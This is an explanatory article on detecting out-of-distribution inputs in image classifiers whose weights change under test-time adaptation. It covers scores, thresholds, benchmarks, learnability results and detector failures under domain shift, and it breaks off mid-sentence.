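# Out-of-distribution detection when the deployed model keeps changing

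## What are out-of-distribution detection and test-time adaptation?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the image shows something that is not on the list. An OOD detector flags those images so that the system using the classifier can do something safer than act on the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a diagnostic system that encounters an unknown disease and a driving system that hands control to a person when it encounters an unfamiliar scene.

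Test-time adaptation (TTA) addresses the drop in accuracy when weather, lighting or cameras change after a model is deployed. TTA updates the model on the unlabelled inputs that the model receives for classification, usually without access to the original training data. The model at the end of training is the source model, and after one or more updates it is an adapted model. Engineers usually build an out-of-distribution detector for a fixed model, but TTA keeps changing the model. Nearly all the evidence on how the two techniques interact comes from image classification.

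Suppose a classifier is trained on pictures from clear days to sort objects on the road into cars, pedestrians and cyclists. One morning there is fog, and a deer, an animal that never appeared in its training pictures, steps onto the road. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses a very similar scene to explain why a deployed vision system has to handle both changes at once.

### From an image to a probability

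The classifier's layers turn an image into features, a list of numbers that summarise what the network has detected in it. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose images of a car on a clear day and a deer produce these values.

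| Input | Logits (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Softmax probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, clear day | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | 0.27 |
| Deer | 2, 1, 1 | 57.6%, 21.2%, 21.2% | 0.98 |

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. Its formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability. With three classes, it peaks at about 1.10 when each has a third.

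The classifier labels the deer a car because it has to choose one of its three classes, whose probabilities always add up to 100%. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out that softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes". Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so 14, 11 and 10 would give the same 93.6% as 4, 1 and 0. High probability is therefore poor evidence that an input is familiar. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%.

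### Fog is one kind of change and the deer another

A car in fog looks different but is still a car. This is domain shift, which many papers call covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between an input and its label, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists causes such as deploying a model at night after training it on daytime images, a camera that starts to blur, and more fog than the designers anticipated. The deer is an example of semantic shift, in which an input belongs to a class that was absent from training.

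Either change can happen without the other, so there are four kinds of input. The abbreviations come from *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024), where "cs" stands for covariate-shifted.

| | Clear day, as in training | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | Car on a clear day (ID) | Car in fog (csID) |
| Unknown class | Deer on a clear day (OOD) | Deer in fog (csOOD) |

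Researchers disagree on what "out of distribution" (OOD) covers. Gao and colleagues note that the term means outside the known classes in research on OOD detection, but outside the familiar visual conditions in research on OOD generalisation. Some surveys use it for both. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts any difference between the training and test distributions, so it would call the foggy car OOD. This broader sense is useful for safety monitoring. Hodge and colleagues want a monitor to detect when a vehicle leaves the conditions its designers planned for, and an alarm about fog would then be correct. From here on, OOD refers only to unknown classes. A car in fog is a known-class (ID) input, so flagging it is a mistake.

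### A score, a threshold and a flag

A detector computes a number for each input, called the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the model assigns to its top class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the name of the field. The detector flags an input if this probability is at or below the threshold. The 91% for noise shows that the probability is a poor measure of confidence, but unknown inputs do tend to score lower than known ones, and a detector needs only that difference. Entropy can also serve as the score, in which case the detector flags high values, and other scores are computed directly from logits or features.

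With a confidence threshold of 70%, the detector accepts the clear-day car at 93.6% and flags the deer at 57.6%. If fog lowers the model's confidence in another car to 65%, the detector flags that car too, which is a false alarm. If the model classifies a horse as a "cyclist" with 90% confidence, the detector accepts it, which is a missed unknown. Raising the threshold catches more unknowns but also causes more false alarms.

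Because every threshold strikes its own bargain, researchers mostly report measures that look beyond a single arbitrary setting.

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random known-class input and a random unknown-class input in the right order. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.
- **FPR95** is the share of unknown-class inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of known-class inputs. Lower is better. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, and the convention treats known classes as the positives, so a false positive in this measure is a missed unknown and not a false alarm.
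- **H-score** is the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy and AUROC: twice their product divided by their sum. It stays closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average does. A model with 90% accuracy and a detector that guesses at 50% gets 64%.
- **OSCR**, the open-set classification rate, comes from Dhamija and colleagues. For each threshold it pairs the share of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly with the share of unknown-class inputs that it accepts. Plotting the pairs gives a curve, and papers often report the area under it.

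AUROC ignores whether the classifier labels the known classes correctly, and combining it with accuracy afterwards does not fully fix this. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves that such combinations can give a better and a worse system the same score. For example, suppose half the known-class inputs score as more familiar than every unknown and the other half as less familiar than every unknown, so that AUROC is 50%. Suppose also that the classifier labels half the known-class inputs correctly. The H-score, one such combination, is 50% whichever half is labelled correctly. The area under the OSCR curve is 50% if the correct labels fall on the familiar-looking half but zero if they fall on the other half, because the system would then have to accept every unknown before accepting any correctly labelled known-class input. In general, according to *OpenAUC*, this area is the probability that a random known-class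 input gets its correct label and also ranks as more familiar than a random unknown.

### How Tent updates a model

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), short for "test entropy", introduced an update that many later methods extend. The update adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which keep the features in a steady range as they pass from one layer to the next.

A normalisation layer adjusts each channel, one of the features the network computes, in two steps. It first subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, which centres the values and standardises their spread. It then multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β, both learned in training, so a value x becomes γ(x − μ)/σ + β. In ordinary batch normalisation, the finished model keeps the μ and σ from its training images and applies them to every later input. If fog lowers contrast and weakens the channels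 that respond to edges, μ and σ from clear-day images no longer normalise those channels correctly.

Tent discards the stored means and standard deviations. For each group of images that arrives together, a batch, it does the following.

1. **Compute batch statistics.** The images pass through the network, and every normalisation layer takes μ and σ from this batch.
2. **Predict.** The network produces softmax probabilities for each image, and the system uses the resulting labels.
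3. **Measure the entropy.** Tent takes the entropy of the batch's predictions and works out how it would respond to a small change in each γ and β.
4. **Change the normalisation parameters.** It moves every γ and β a little in the direction that lowers the entropy. All other weights stay as they were; the scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

The new statistics apply to the current batch, but γ and β are updated after the predictions, so their new values take effect only from the next batch.

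Lowering entropy makes predictions more confident, which does not obviously make them more correct. Wang and colleagues chose it because, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and entropy rose with heavier corruption. Their results support the choice for known classes. On corrupted versions of small photographs in ten classes, the source model got 40.8% wrong. Recomputing the statistics alone reduced this to 17.3%, and the full method, which adds entropy minimisation, reduced it to 14.3%, in a test that let the model adapt to the images before classifying them. None of the test images belonged to an unknown class. Tent uses no labels, so a deer in the batch contributes to μ and σ and to the entropy update just as a car does.

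Vision transformers, a newer design, typically have no batch statistics to recompute because they use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and spread within a single image. Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues compare on such a network change only the scales and shifts.

### Changing domains, unknown classes, or both

Early work on TTA adapted a model to one new domain, then reset it to the source model before the next. Driving conditions change without such breaks. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, describe weather that changes from sunny to cloudy to rainy, and a car that leaves a tunnel into light that overexposes its camera. In their setting, continual TTA, the model labels current inputs and updates itself for future ones through a sequence of domains, without a reset. It receives no signal when the domain changes and has no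 access to the training data.

Open-set TTA adds unknown classes to the stream. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) were the first to study it, in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*. One of their examples is a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its training set had no classes for guardrails or garbage trucks, and it labeled both as road. Studies of open-set TTA usually apply the same domain shift to unknown and known inputs. Gao and colleagues defend this choice because both are likely to undergo the same shift in deployment, as when fog obscures deer and cars alike, and because it makes the unknowns harder to detect.

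Yang and colleagues combine the two settings as open-set continual TTA. In each domain i, the test inputs follow the mixture

P_i = (1 − κ) K_i + κ U_i

where K_i is the distribution of known-class inputs in that domain, U_i that of unknown-class inputs, and κ (kappa) the unknown share. Setting κ to zero gives back continual TTA with known classes only. (Gao and colleagues write a similar mixture with the letter π for the *known* share, which invites misreading.) The main experiments set κ to 0.5, so that half of everything on the road is, in effect, a deer. Yang and colleagues also try shares down to 10%. Their batches are random draws, so the mix varies a little from one to the next, whereas Gao and colleagues put equal numbers of each kind in every batch. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, object that a constant share is unrealistic: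 in practice it drifts, and a whole batch may be unknown.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments use artificially corrupted images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote programs for 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C applies these corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, the small photographs in ten classes on which Tent cut the error. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the corrupted images only for testing, not for training. Studies of adaptation generally use the highest severity and treat the corruptions as successive domains.

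To get images of unknown classes, researchers apply the same corruptions to a dataset whose classes do not overlap with the known ones. Researchers often pair CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C, which contains corrupted photographs of house numbers, or with CIFAR-100-C, which is more similar to CIFAR-10-C. They pair ImageNet-C with datasets such as ImageNet-O-C, which contains objects that resemble ImageNet's but belong to other classes, and Textures-C, which contains patterns such as cracked mud.

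Gao and colleagues ran a source model without adaptation on one of these pairs, CIFAR-10-C mixed with SVHN-C. It labelled 81.7% of the known-class images correctly and reached an AUROC of 77.9%, which gives an H-score of about 80%. The area under the OSCR curve was lower, at 68.4%. FPR95 was 79.5%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the known-class images also accepted about four in five of the house-number images from SVHN-C.

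## Where does a detector rely on a fixed model and a matching domain?

To compute FPR95, researchers set the threshold on the known-class images in the test set. An operator cannot do this because nobody has labelled the images the detector will receive after deployment, such as those taken in fog. The operator has to choose the threshold before deployment, using known-class images from training conditions, and its meaning then depends on three premises.

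1. **Matching domain.** Known-class inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training.
2. **Fixed weights.** The weights that produce a score are the weights for which the operator set the threshold.
3. **No memory.** Earlier test inputs have no influence on later scores.

A formula for the false-alarm rate gives each premise a place. Let s_θ(x) be the OOD score that a model with weights θ (theta) gives to input x, with higher scores for less familiar inputs, and let τ (tau) be the threshold. If K is the distribution of known-class inputs, the false-alarm rate is

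F(K, θ, τ) = the probability that s_θ(x) > τ, for x drawn from K

The operator picks the threshold τ so that the false-alarm rate F(K₀, θ₀, τ) is, say, 5%, where K₀ is the training distribution and θ₀ the weights of the source model. After n batches in some domain i, the rate is F(K_i, θ_n, τ). It stays at 5% if the domain matches (K_i = K₀) and the weights are fixed (θ_n = θ₀). Because of the no-memory premise, F needs no separate argument for earlier inputs. Under test-time adaptation, however, θ_n depends on every earlier batch, so two copies of one model can end up with different false-alarm rates after being used on different roads.

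The last two premises can fail separately. Installing a newly trained version of the model changes the weights without any influence from test inputs. A detector that stores the features of images it has flagged, and compares later images with them, depends on earlier test inputs even though the weights stay fixed. Tent's batch statistics cause a related problem even before the first update, because they make an image's score depend on the other images in its batch.

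The distribution of unknown classes does not appear in F, so even when all three premises hold, the threshold limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed unknowns.

### How 5% becomes 17% or 19%

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate a fixed threshold with known-class values that follow N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a cut-off at 1.96. A two-sided detector would flag every value above 1.96 or below -1.96. The same setting shows what happens when the domain or the weights change but the cut-off stays at 1.96.

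| What changes | Mean and standard deviation of known-class values | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 and 1 | 5.0% |
| The domain moves the mean by 1 | 1 and 1 | 17.0% |
| An update stretches features by 1.5 | 0 and 1.5 | 19.1% |
| The domain moves, then the update stretches | 1.5 and 1.5 | 39.0% |
| An update shrinks features to 0.7 of their size | 0 and 0.7 | 0.5% |

In the second row, the upper cut-off is 0.96 standard deviations from the new mean, so 16.8% of values lie above it, and another 0.2% lie below the lower cut-off. In the third row, both cut-offs are 1.96/1.5 = 1.31 standard deviations from the mean, with 9.6% of values beyond each. The same stretch could build up over 41 updates if each enlarged the features by 1%, a change too small to notice.

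Despite the apparent improvement in the last row, the shrinkage makes the detector miss more unknown inputs. Suppose the values for unknown inputs have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The original detector flags 85% of them, but after the shrinkage it flags only 58%, because their values have also moved towards zero. This would not show up in AUROC, since multiplying every value by the same number leaves their order unchanged. For the same reason, an operator who knows that a pure stretch has happened can undo it with a new cut-off (2.94 instead of 1.96 restores the 5%). But if a domain shift brings known-class inputs closer to the unknown ones, no cut-off recovers the old performance.

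Zhang and colleagues kept the known-class values unchanged and gave the unknowns a mean of 2, close to the cut-off. The detector then missed nearly half of the unknowns, even though nothing had drifted.

### What each detector keeps from training

Detectors differ in how much they store besides the threshold. The four below are post-hoc methods, which score inputs with an already trained classifier. Lu and colleagues separate these from test-time methods, which also use test inputs to improve detection. As published, all four satisfy the no-memory premise, so this section compares how they depend on the domain and the weights.

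The energy score needs the least. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute it from the logits z alone:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_c), summed over the classes c

Lower energy means a more familiar input. With the formula's temperature set to 1, the clear-day car, with logits 4, 1 and 0, has an energy of −4.07, and the deer, with 2, 1 and 1, has −2.55. Adding 10 to each of the car's logits would lower its energy to −14.07 but leave its softmax probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with an image of a house number. Their top softmax probabilities were 1.00 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of unknown images, switching from softmax to energy lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%.

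The energy detector stores only its threshold, so its most important assumption is that the weights stay fixed. Suppose an update adds 2 to every logit. The softmax probabilities stay the same, but every energy falls by 2. A threshold of −3.5 used to separate the car from the deer, but the deer's energy is now −4.55, so the detector accepts it. Entropy minimisation does not prevent this kind of drift, because entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities.

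Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance in feature space instead. From the training images they compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how features vary around those means and with one another. For a new image with features f(x), the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

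M(x) = the minimum over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by how much the features usually vary. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 1 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 3, and 36 when it is 0.5. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and images of house numbers as the unknown data, FPR95 was 67.5% for the maximum softmax probability and 45.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. It fell to 3.6% when Lee and colleagues (2018) also changed each input slightly and combined distances from several layers.

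This score relies most heavily on a matching domain. It gives the most weight to features that hardly vary among clear-day images, so if fog shifts one of them slightly, that can outweigh a large change in another feature. Model updates also affect the score, because the stored means describe the source model's features.

The Mahalanobis distance suits features that form a bell-shaped cloud around each class mean. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether a trained network's features have this shape and rejected the assumption. Their detector stores the feature vector of each training image, scaled to length 1. For CIFAR-10, it stores 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each. It scores a new image by the distance from its scaled vector to the k-th nearest stored vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The threshold typically accepts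 95% of known-class data.

Averaged over five sets of unknown images, the nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. But the Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

Sun and colleagues note that the vectors "only need to be extracted once after the training is completed." This convenience depends on the weights staying fixed. Once an update changes the network, the detector compares a vector from the new network with stored vectors from the old one. Scaling the vectors to length 1 cancels a uniform stretch, like the one in the Gaussian example, but not a change of direction. Rebuilding the bank would require the training images, which a system under test-time adaptation usually does not have.

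*ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. The features of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which span a principal subspace. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside this subspace is its residual. The method multiplies the residual's length by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an imaginary extra class, whose softmax probability is the OOD score. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), α is the average largest logit of known-class data divided by their average residual length.

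Suppose those averages are 4 and 2, so that α is 2. A clear-day car with a residual of 2 gets an extra logit of 4 and a score of 48%. A deer with a residual of 3 gets an extra logit of 6 and a score of 97%. If fog raises the car's residual to 3 but leaves its own logits unchanged, its score rises to 87%, much closer to the deer's score than to its own on a clear day. ViM therefore depends most on the assumption of a matching domain, although a change of weights would also make the subspace and α out of date.

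*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups the last three detectors together because they all rely on training-data statistics, which can become invalid as the domain drifts.

### Why researchers accepted the premises

Assuming a fixed model and a matching domain makes out-of-distribution detection more manageable. A difference in scores between two groups of images should then come from their classes, which is what a detector is meant to respond to. The assumptions also make benchmarks repeatable, because each image has one score regardless of batch order or size. Two laboratories with the same network and images will therefore get the same AUROC.

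An engineer can also validate a fixed detector. If it flags 5% of 10,000 fresh known-class images, the true false-alarm rate is very probably between 4.6% and 5.4%, and that result stays valid as long as the premises hold. If the model updates itself, the same test describes only the version tested. Convenience also mattered. Liu and colleagues stress that energy works on any trained classifier without retraining, and Lee, Yang and colleagues say post-hoc methods are popular because they are easy to use.

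Many standard benchmarks do not fully isolate differences in class, because they pair datasets that also differ in style, such as photographs of objects and handwritten digits. A detector can do well on such a pair by reacting to the style, but the same reaction would cause false alarms when fog changes how known classes look.

### A test on one image

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes detection as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the image comes from the training distribution, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution. The detector computes a score, which is a statistic chosen in advance, and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes the threshold.

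A detector is correct to reject the null hypothesis that an image of a car in fog comes from the training distribution, but the flag is a false alarm because the car is a known class. Testing whether an image comes from the training distribution is equivalent to testing whether it shows a known class only when the domain matches.

Testing each image separately also ignores how many earlier images the detector flagged. If it has flagged 40% of all images since dawn, a likely explanation is fog, a drifting model or a sudden increase in unknowns.

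Jaziri and colleagues prove a further limit on any single score. Many different images usually share the same score. Shifting some of the training distribution's probability between images with equal scores therefore produces a new distribution of images with the same distribution of scores. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only 5% of inputs from this new distribution. The proof constructs two such distributions, whose score distributions also match each other.

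Their experiments with CIFAR-10 also suggest that a high score alone does not show whether the cause is an alteration, such as fog, or a new class, such as deer. Several detectors separated the original images well from both altered images and new classes. But the scores for altered images and new classes overlapped heavily, and attempts to tell the two apart by score were much less accurate.

### What known-class data alone can teach

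These limits concern a given score, whereas *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines what any method could learn from known-class data. In its setting, a learner receives labelled examples of the known classes and produces a rule that labels every input as a known class or as "unknown". The test inputs mix unknowns with new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The theory therefore assumes a matching domain and a fixed rule.

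Fang and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration. They prove that it is not learnable without restrictions on those pairs.

Detection is difficult when the known and unknown distributions overlap, meaning that both can produce the same inputs. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every input, known or unknown, is the same blurred picture. If unknowns make up 10% of the stream, the best rule is to accept the picture, which is wrong 10% of the time. If they make up 90%, the best rule is to flag it, which is also wrong 10% of the time. The training data are identical in both cases, so a detector trained on them must apply the same rule to both streams, and either rule will be wrong 90%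 of the time in one of them.

The general proof uses the same logic. The error of any single rule changes linearly as the share of unknowns rises from zero to one. When knowns and unknowns overlap, the lowest achievable error does not change linearly, so no single rule can achieve it at every share.

Detection can still fail when known and unknown data don't overlap, because a finite set of training examples leaves gaps where an unknown class could sit. For rules built from neural networks, including those that put a threshold on softmax or energy, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs of known and unknown distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so knowing that the number is finite is little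 help in estimating how many training examples would be enough. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to AUROC, which does not depend on the share of unknowns, and reaches similar impossibility results.

A detector can still reach an AUROC above 90% on a benchmark. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers a very large family of problems, and a particular problem can be much easier than the hardest one in its family. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will handle every scenario, so designers need different ones for different settings. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that if known-class data cannot suffice without strong assumptions, a detector should also learn from the inputs it receives in deployment, which would mean deliberately giving up the no-memory premise.

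The most useful positive result requires every unknown input to lie more than some distance d from every known one. Given this gap and some technical conditions, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable and that the nearest-neighbour detector approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. They leave open whether detection is feasible for closely related classes, such as those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

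Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary from one distribution to another. Under this definition, OOD detection is learnable if there is a gap between in-distribution and OOD data, or if the two do not overlap and their distributions are smooth enough. A lack of overlap alone is still not enough, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have properties like these.

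Their learning procedure accepts an input only if no unknown class compatible with the training examples could have produced it. With a gap of d, it accepts any input within d of a training example and flags the rest. As more examples fill in the known region, false alarms disappear. But if fog moves an image of a car more than d from every clear-day example, the rule flags it, and collecting more clear-day examples within the same region does not help. If the rule measures distance in feature space, updating the network changes the distances, so a value of d that was right for the source model may be wrong for the adapted one.

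## What fails when the domain changes but the model stays fixed?

If a model was trained on images of cars but not deer, fog can move car images farther from the training data and deer images closer to it. A detector that measures distance from the training data then wrongly rejects more cars and wrongly accepts more deer, although the model's weights have not changed.

Suppose the detector uses a single feature. The feature's values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for clear-day cars, and one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation for clear-day deer. The detector flags an image if its value lies more than 1.96 from 0, the centre of the training data. Fog adds the same amount to every image's value.

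| Fog adds | Mean for cars and deer | Cars flagged | Deer accepted | AUROC of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 4 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 3 and 7 | 85.1% | under 0.1% | 99.8% |
| −2 | −2 and 2 | 51.6% | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| −3 | −3 and 1 | 85.1% | 83.0% | 8.1% |

When fog adds 3, distance still ranks deer and cars correctly, so a higher threshold would stop the false alarms. When fog subtracts 3, no threshold helps, because in 92% of deer-car pairs the deer is now closer to the training data than the car is. Counting flags would not reveal the failure either. If half the images show deer, the detector flags about 51% of all images both on a clear day and in this fog.

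The deer's values are still 4 higher than the cars' on average. A score that used the value itself instead of its distance from 0 would have an AUROC of 99.8% in every row. Fog has shifted both classes' average values by the same amount, but the detector still measures distance from 0.

### Full-spectrum detection

Early benchmarks could not reveal this problem. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) observed in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that existing studies either left domain-shifted images of known classes out of the test or counted them as OOD. They proposed full-spectrum detection, in which a detector must accept known classes in new domains while still flagging unknown classes. Their test images fall into four groups: known classes in the training domain, known classes in a new domain, unknown classes that resemble the training images (near-OOD), and unknown classes that look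 very different (far-OOD).

In one of three benchmarks, a model learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single regional image bank. The detector should accept chest X-rays from other sources and flag bone X-rays, CT scans and everyday photographs. In another, the model learns to recognise handwritten digits, and the detector should accept photographed house numbers but flag pictures of clothing and scenery. On the digits benchmark, the energy score rated every image as known, so it raised no false alarms but missed every image it should have flagged.

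Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove the domain's effect from the score. Their detector separately estimates how probable an image's high-level features and its style are under the training data. It measures style by the means and standard deviations of features in the network's first layer. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the feature probability to the style probability. If fog makes both a car's features and the image's style a hundred times less probable, the score stays the same. This assumes that style and class vary independently, which is doubtful for fog thick enough to hide a car's outline.

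The new setting soon became part of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark meant to replace the inconsistent tests in more than 100 earlier works. *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) accompanied version 1.5, which covers 40 methods and six benchmarks, two of them full-spectrum.

### Frozen detectors under the same corruption

Lee, Yang and colleagues applied the same corruption to known and unknown images, as studies of open-set test-time adaptation usually do. They compared 19 existing detectors with their own, DART, which follows the changing domain while the classifier stays fixed. Seventeen of the 19 also keep their scoring rule fixed.

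The main test used RegNetY, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, with five sets of unknown images and all 15 standard corruptions at the highest severity. Each batch contained 100 known-class and 100 unknown-class images. Lee, Yang and colleagues computed the AUROC within each batch and averaged it over 100 batches per setting. They repeated the test with another ImageNet network, ResNet-50, and with a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the fixed detectors.

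| Detector | Uses training statistics | Clean ImageNet, RegNetY | Corrupted ImageNet, RegNetY | Corrupted ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 86.9% | 72.8% | 61.7% | 61.6% |
| Energy | No | 85.5% | 76.2% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| ViM | Yes | 87.6% | 30.3% | 21.0% | 62.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 75.9% | 37.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
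| Mahalanobis, one layer | Yes | 80.6% | 26.3% | 22.2% | 59.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | 91.0% | 50.7% | 46.6% | 64.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Yes | 90.5% | 62.0% | 75.9% | 63.3% |

With RegNetY, the ten fixed detectors that use training statistics averaged 83% on clean images and 48% on corrupted ones. The average for the seven that don't use them fell only from 82% to 77%. That smaller drop partly reflects GradNorm, which scores images by the size of the model's gradients and rose from 57% to 77%. Among the other six, the energy score lost nine points and the softmax probability lost fourteen.

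Several of these detectors do much worse than guessing, although the average is near 50%. The Mahalanobis distance scores 26.3%, which means it ranks the unknown image as the more familiar one in about 74% of pairs, as in the last row of the fog example. FPR95 also rose from 57% to 97% for ViM, and even the energy score's rose from 38% to 69%. These increases don't include any harm from an outdated threshold, because FPR95 resets the threshold on the corrupted images.

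Lee, Yang and colleagues would expect these losses from outdated training statistics. The length of the feature vectors seems to be part of the problem. Mahalanobis++ scales every vector to length 1 before computing its statistics, and it beats the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by 36 points with RegNetY and by 54 with ResNet-50. But length cannot explain all the losses, because the nearest-neighbour detector also scales its vectors and still falls to 37.8% with RegNetY.

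The collapse depends on the network and the dataset. With ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ does better under corruption than either the energy score or the softmax probability, although it uses training statistics and they do not. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the fixed detectors that use training statistics score 63%, compared with 62% for those that don't. The CIFAR-100 classifier was trained on images altered to make it more robust to corruption, which may have kept its features closer to the stored statistics, though the experiment does not test this.

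Training on a much broader range of images reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. Lee, Yang and colleagues also tested detectors built on CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text. The AUROC of one of them, MCM, fell from 96.4% on clean images to 81.4% on corrupted ones, while its FPR95 rose from 14% to 63%.

### Smog over street scenes

Detectors for driving often score every pixel to locate unknown objects in the road. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) tested six such detectors on street scenes from the Fishyscapes benchmark, into which unfamiliar objects had been blended. Adding smog, colour shifts and blur to the same scenes lowered the average AUROC from 96% to 73%.

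PEBAL, which had learned from extra examples of unknown objects, fell furthest, from 99.6%, the highest of the six detectors, to 67.6%, the lowest. Its false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate rose from 1.5% to 97.2%. Gao, Yan and He found that detectors tended to give high uncertainty scores to pixels of known classes, which leads to false alarms. In the digits benchmark, the energy score had the opposite problem, giving low uncertainty to unknown inputs.

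The public Fishyscapes set has only 30 of these composite scenes, and the smog is artificial. Results on real photographs give some support, since the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 96.8% on the clean composites but 62.9% on 60 internet photographs of road hazards. However, the unknown objects in the two sets also differ, so the change of domain may explain only part of the gap.

### Do the features mix, or do they only move?

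Yang, Chen and Huang attribute the failure to a collapse of the feature space. They plotted features from a vision transformer with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions. Known and unknown images still formed separate clusters after a change in brightness, but the clusters merged in fog.

They also measured each image's distance from the known classes, defined as one minus the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and the classifier's weights for each class. Under severe shifts, the distances for images from known and unknown classes overlapped substantially. With the energy score, the unadapted model reached an AUROC of 68.0% on corrupted ImageNet. On LAION-C, a benchmark with harsher distortions such as mosaics and stickers, it reached only 55.2%, and it labelled 16.2% of the known-class images correctly.

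Lee, Yang and colleagues report that images of known and unknown classes remain almost linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide most of one group from most of the other. To find the direction that separates them, they average the features of each group and take the vector *d* from the unknown-class mean to the known-class mean. Projecting the image features onto *d* produced distinct clusters both with and without corruption. The direction drifts as the domain changes, so one that worked on a clear day may not work in fog.

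Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a value can fall far from its mean, shows when such a direction works. Along *d*, the two means are ‖d‖ apart. An image ends up on the wrong side of the midpoint only if it strays at least ‖d‖/2 from its own mean. If the variance of each group along *d* is at most v, the share of images that do so is at most

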